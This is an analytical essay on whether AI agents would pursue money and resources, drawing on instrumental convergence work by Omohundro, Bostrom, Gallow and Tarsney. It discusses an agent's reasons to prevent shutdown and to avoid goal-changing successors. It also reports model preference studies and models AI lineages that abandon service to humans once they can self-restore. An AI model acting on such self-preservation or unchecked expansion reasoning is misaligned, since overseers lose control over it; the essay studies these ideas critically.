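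Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why software couldn't play chess or manage someone's finances without wanting to do either. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use a modest sense of "want", in which a system has preferences if they are a convenient part of explaining its behaviour. In that sense, an agent wants money if it keeps looking for new ways to get some when the old ones fail, even if it feels nothing.

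### The chess robot

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that AI systems tend to acquire resources even if nobody builds them to be greedy. The example is a robot that cares only about chess and takes whatever actions seem most likely to achieve its goal. If somebody turns it off, it plays no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. Better software helps in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal, including chess, so it also has a reason to get more of them. Omohundro doesn't list money among these resources, but it can buy most of them.

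This reasoning only works if the robot pursues its goal consistently. Omohundro expects capable systems to become consistent because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will burn petrol driving in circles. A system that can examine its own workings has a reason to remove such faults before anyone exploits them. Bostrom is less sure that it would do this, because an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who could exploit them.

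### Why not stop at a modest level?

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant system might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island, so intelligence doesn't guarantee moderate goals.

He considered the reply that people accumulate far more than they need largely for social reasons, such as status, friends and influence. An AI with nobody to impress might therefore stop once it had enough computing power to run its own mind and perhaps a virtual world to live in.

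Bostrom rejects this because resources have many uses besides showing off. With advanced technology, an agent could turn them into faster thinking, a longer running time, backups and defences, which could use up more than a planet's worth of material. Acquiring more would also become far easier. Once an agent could build a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from whatever it finds, it would need to build only the first one. Expanding further would then take so little effort that even a tiny benefit would justify it. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to guard the planet or to calculate better ways of running it.

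Bostrom's argument is weaker for today's agents because it assumes that resources are cheap to acquire. He accepts that agents without cheap ways to acquire resources may often find that getting more isn't worth the investment, and that latecomers may find their rivals have taken everything. An agent that pays for every chip-hour and loses every bid on a job site has both problems. His argument is mainly about a system far more capable than any human and without serious rivals, so it gives much weaker support to the idea that a small AI-run business would try to expand forever.

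### A theorem, a website and paperclips

A goal is bounded if there is a limit to how well anything can satisfy it. An agent with an unbounded goal could always do better, by any amount.

Proving one theorem is a bounded goal for an agent. If each attempt costs $10 and has an independent 5% chance of success, $1,000 buys 100 attempts and a 99.4% chance of a proof. A second $1,000 can add at most 0.6 percentage points. A famous open problem might take a better model or years of computing, so a bounded goal can still justify accumulating a large fortune, but the agent has little use for the money once it has the proof.

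Bostrom doubts that even an agent like this would stop. In his example, an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips has made them, but it can't be absolutely certain that they meet the specification. As long as nothing else would serve its goal better, it keeps testing them and acquiring resources for more tests, even though each test adds less confidence than the last.

The argument that an agent with a small goal will keep accumulating assumes that taking extra resources doesn't conflict with anything else it cares about. If the tenth check of a proof raises the agent's confidence by one part in a billion, even a very slight preference for leaving the money with its owner would outweigh that gain. A small goal therefore isn't enough to make an agent stop, and a designer who wants it to stop also has to give it some reason to care about the downsides of taking more.

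An agent that wants to keep a website of tide tables running can't do better than a working website, but it can always make failure slightly less likely. Suppose a reserve of one month's costs leaves a 16% chance that the website closes within a year, and each further month of reserve halves that chance. The third month lowers it from 8% to 4%, and the tenth from about 0.06% to 0.03%. At some point, earning another month's costs adds more risk than the extra reserve removes, because a new line of business can expose the agent to fraud or get its accounts closed. The agent should stop accumulating money at that point, probably with a modest sum in the bank.

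An agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible always has a use for more money, because the billionth paperclip counts for as much as the first. It can still run short of steel or good investments. Most jobs that people give agents are more like the theorem or the website, but an operator who tells an agent to make as much money as it can has given it a goal much like making paperclips.

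### When to reinvest and when to spend

Even the paperclip maker has to spend its money eventually, because money in the business makes no paperclips. Suppose that a dollar buys 100 paperclips, now or later. The agent can spend the dollar today or leave it in the business for a month, where it grows at a rate g. During that month there is a probability r that the agent loses the money, because a thief gets the key to its wallet or a host closes its account. The agent may also be impatient, so that it values next month's paperclips at a fraction d less than today's. Waiting is better if

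(1 + g) × (1 − r) × (1 − d) > 1

When the rates are small, this is close to g > r + d, so reinvesting is better than spending only while the growth rate exceeds the risk of loss plus impatience.

If a business grows 5% a month with a 2% monthly risk of losing everything, $100 becomes $102.90 on average after a month, so an agent with no impatience should reinvest. With an 8% risk, the average falls to $96.60, and the agent should spend the money now. Over a year, the $100 has a 78% chance of growing to $180 in the safer business and a 37% chance in the riskier one. Otherwise, the agent ends up with nothing. An agent with an impatience of 4% a month should spend the money now even in the safer business, because the 2% risk and 4% impatience add up to more than the 5% growth.

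The growth rate in this rule is the return on the next dollar, which can differ greatly from the growth of the whole fortune. An agent with $1 billion might find room for only $10 million in new copies that return 5% a month. That return would add just 0.05% a month to its fortune, but the agent should still invest the $10 million and spend the rest. Bostrom makes a related point about expansion into space, where an agent's resources can't keep growing exponentially because nothing travels faster than light. Each new spacecraft may still bring back far more resources than it uses. An impatient agent gives less weight to both the resources a future spacecraft would use and those it would bring back, so impatience need not stop the expansion.

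If growth always exceeded risk and impatience, an agent that followed this rule would never make a paperclip. In practice, good investments run out, the return falls, and the agent starts spending. Until then, an observer who saw only the accumulation couldn't tell whether the agent wanted paperclips or wanted money for its own sake.

The rule also assumes that a later dollar does as much for the goal as an earlier one, which is often false for a bounded goal. If $1,000 of computing is certain to finish a proof, an agent with $1,000 gains nothing by waiting until it has $1,050, and any risk of loss is a reason to spend the money now.

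### Does accumulation follow by default?

Something can be useful to an agent without being worth the trouble of getting. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. The second claim is much harder to establish, because agents can have several goals and may not be willing to sacrifice the rest for one. Gallow says a billion dollars might help him with his own projects, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he would rather have the time and might well fail.

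Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligent AI could acquire resources at much lower cost. He answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can call its costs low without knowing its desires. This goes a little too far, because whatever an agent's goal is, it can't use the same chip-hour both to earn money and to pursue that goal, and a more efficient agent needs fewer chip-hours to earn a dollar. But he is right that an agent's desires can create other costs, such as delay. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to build a fortune first.

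Gallow then looked for means that would serve most goals. He imagined an agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked whether it would be more likely to make some choices than others. If the agent has n options, a bias towards one means that it has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later, but none towards acquiring resources.

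Random desires are a reasonable way to represent complete ignorance about an agent, but companies don't choose an agent's goals at random. Gallow thinks it fair to suppose that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, though he sets the point aside. If developers reward an agent for a shop's closing balance, it may learn to pursue money even if a randomly chosen agent wouldn't. His result weakens the case that nearly every capable AI would accumulate wealth, but it gives little reason to think that an AI trained to accumulate wealth wouldn't do so.

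Researchers have also tried to prove mathematically that AI agents tend to seek power. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes that these proofs support the conclusion people draw from them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that they assume too much about the agent's goals or its surroundings. He uses a more general model, in which an agent faces a series of choices and chance events and picks the plan with the best expected result by its own standards. The agent's goals are random, as in Gallow's study. He concludes that power is useful for most goals in at least some sense, but that this may not help much in predicting what an agent will do.

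A choice between two doors illustrates both parts of this conclusion. The first door lets an agent choose outcome A or B, and the second lets it choose A, B or C. The second door is at least as good for any goal, and if the agent's goals are random, C is its favourite a third of the time. Free money is like the second door, because an agent can always leave it unspent. But if the second door offers only C and D, the better door depends on what the agent wants. Money that takes a month of computing to earn is more like this second case, because the agent gives up whatever else it could have done that month.

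Tarsney shows that no general measure of power can rank every pair of options, so an observer often has to know an agent's goals to predict its choice. The choice is easier to predict if the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because one option then gives it access to almost any outcome. A small agent choosing between writing essays and bidding on jobs is far from that position. Every goal in Tarsney's model is bounded, because the model has finitely many outcomes, so an agent doesn't need an insatiable goal to have a use for power.

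### Would an agent trust its successor?

Training a successor is risky for an agent that wants to keep its present goals. New weights may bring new goals, and the successor could then spend the money on something the old model never wanted. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that an AI may avoid training a successor for this reason. Omohundro had also noted that a better algorithm helps an agent forever, but a small accidental change in its goals could do harm for just as long. He expected AI systems to study themselves closely before making changes, but still to make them.

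How much risk of changed goals an agent should accept from a training run depends on how much the run would raise profit. In the earlier profit model, a run that raised earnings per copy by 20% multiplied profit by about 2.5 once the agent had added more copies. If training were free and a successor with different goals were worth nothing to the agent, that run would be worthwhile as long as the chance of producing such a successor was below 60%. If profit rose by only 20%, the limit would be about 17%. Both limits would be lower if the successor actively worked against the old goals. The agent might reduce the danger by keeping the old weights and giving the successor a small budget at first.

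Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. A woman who loses interest in the piano and stops practising, for example, isn't pursuing any of her current goals badly. But an agent deciding whether to pay for a training run still has its old goals, and a successor with different goals looks like a bad purchase by that standard.

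Salib's argument therefore doesn't give an agent much reason to stop accumulating, but it could change what the agent buys. Buying another instance of the same weights is safer than buying a retrained model, although two instances with different instructions and memories can still behave differently. An agent that bought only copies would reach diminishing returns sooner, because it couldn't train them to earn more.

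### Does a copy count as oneself?

Bostrom suggests that a software agent may not care much whether any particular running program survives. Such agents can duplicate themselves and might also exchange memories and skills, so for some purposes it may make more sense to track which goals continue than which programs do. For example, if an agent wants the tide tables online, any instance that keeps them there serves that goal.

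Copying would be different for an agent whose goal refers to itself. Two identical instances might each want "this instance" to keep running, and they would be rivals if there were money for only one. Paying for a copy would then be more like funding a competitor than growing. Philosophers have not settled whether an exact copy of a person would be the same person, and Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether a copied digital mind is a new individual or another instance of the old one. The agent's reason to accumulate depends more on whether its goal counts the copy's success as the agent's own.

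### Minds that could enjoy more

Shulman and Bostrom argue that AI systems with conscious experiences and their own interests could be "super-beneficiaries", meaning that they would get far more well-being than people do from the same resources. For example, if the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten such systems for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life.

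A digital mind could also pay to run faster. At 1,000 times human speed, it would experience 1,000 years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom expect that doubling the hardware would at first nearly double the experience, and that further speed would become expensive only near the limits of the technology. People can't buy time this way, and an extra dollar adds less to their happiness as their income rises. Designers might also remove the boredom that makes people tire of repeated pleasures. The satisfaction gained from each extra dollar could therefore fall much more slowly for a digital mind than for a billionaire.

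But a mind that benefits easily from resources need not want many of them. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist. This is already true, so the mind has no reason to earn money. An AI built to make paperclips, by contrast, might feel nothing and still want every chip on earth. Digital minds may also not exist long enough to enjoy what they earn. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could cause older minds to be deleted frequently and replaced by newer ones on the same hardware.

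### What models say they prefer

Researchers can test what present-day models prefer by having them choose between outcomes. A study led by Mantas Mazeika gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and used their choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. Larger models chose more consistently, and the choices stayed stable when the researchers translated or rephrased the questions. Some models seemed to value their own well-being above that of humans. The same method can test whether a model would prefer controlling more chips or starting more instances to other outcomes it values.

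The answers may depend on what the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models such choices both as bare questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They collected more than 1.2 million choices across two experiments. In the one on how models value 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but rankings within a category varied substantially.

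The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also shifted with the task, by a median factor of 2.47. A model that seems willing to give up ten of one thing for one of another when asked directly might give up about 25, or only four, while writing a Reddit post. Choices about self-preservation were among the most dependent on context, and rewording the question mattered much less than changing the task.

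A model's statement in a questionnaire that it wants more chips is therefore weak evidence of what it would want while running a shop, and even weaker evidence of what it would do. The OpenLife agents became more active after researchers changed their instructions, which is consistent with the idea that an agent's apparent ambition depends partly on what people tell it about itself.

### Growth without desire

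AI systems that reinvest could become common even if none of them wants wealth. Two families of agents might each earn a 5% surplus a month. The first spends all of it on new instances, perhaps only because its software contains a line that rents another server whenever the balance is high enough. The second pays half to its developer and spends the rest on new instances. If these rates hold for ten years, the first family grows about 349-fold and the second about 19-fold. If they started at the same size, the first would then make up about 95% of all the instances.

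In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) study this kind of natural selection mathematically. They call a group of instances that share a policy a lineage. An instance can use all its resources to replicate, or give up a fraction c of them to provide a service to humans. Instances that provide no service multiply faster in normal times. But occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits the whole lineage, and humans may prefer to restore the instances that helped them, so providing the service acts as insurance against such shocks.

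This insurance is worth buying only while the lineage depends on human help. If humans always recognise which instances helped them, and help only after shocks, selection favours some service to humans when

lineage's own capacity to restore instances / human capacity to restore them < p / ((1 − p) × c)

Here p is the chance of a shock in each cycle of training and deployment. If that chance is 2% and the service uses 10% of an instance's resources, the limit is about 0.2, so pure replication grows fastest once a lineage can restore a fifth as many instances as humans can. The limit is lower if humans sometimes restore the wrong instances. If humans also pay for the service in normal times, and the extra reward for helping covers the resources it uses, selection favours lineages in which every instance provides it.

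Growth can itself push a lineage past the limit. Humans can restore only so many instances, so a larger population gets less help per instance. For this to eliminate the service permanently in Lo and Zhao's model, the lineage has to be able to grow without any human help:

p × log(share that survives a shock unaided) + (1 − p) × log(growth factor in a normal cycle) > 0

The logarithms are there because each cycle multiplies the lineage's size. Suppose that a lineage grows by 50% in a normal cycle and a shock comes once in 20 cycles. Nineteen normal cycles multiply its size about 2,200-fold. If half the instances survive the shock, the lineage ends up about 1,100 times its original size. If only 3 in 10,000 survive, it ends up about a third smaller than it began, and it can't keep growing without human help.

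A lineage can also spend money on its own recovery, for example by paying for backups. In Lo and Zhao's model, once a dollar spent on backups saves more instances than a dollar spent on helping humans, selection abruptly switches from favoring help to favoring backups. This can happen even if no instance dislikes people or understands what a backup is for.

These results come from a model whose shocks and survival rates were not measured in real AI systems. The OpenLife agents were far from meeting the growth condition, since they would have stopped without the researchers' allowance. The big AI companies' models have many more instances, but people still decide whether to spend the revenue on more chips. As long as people keep buying chips, a family of models can spread even if no instance has the goal of making money.
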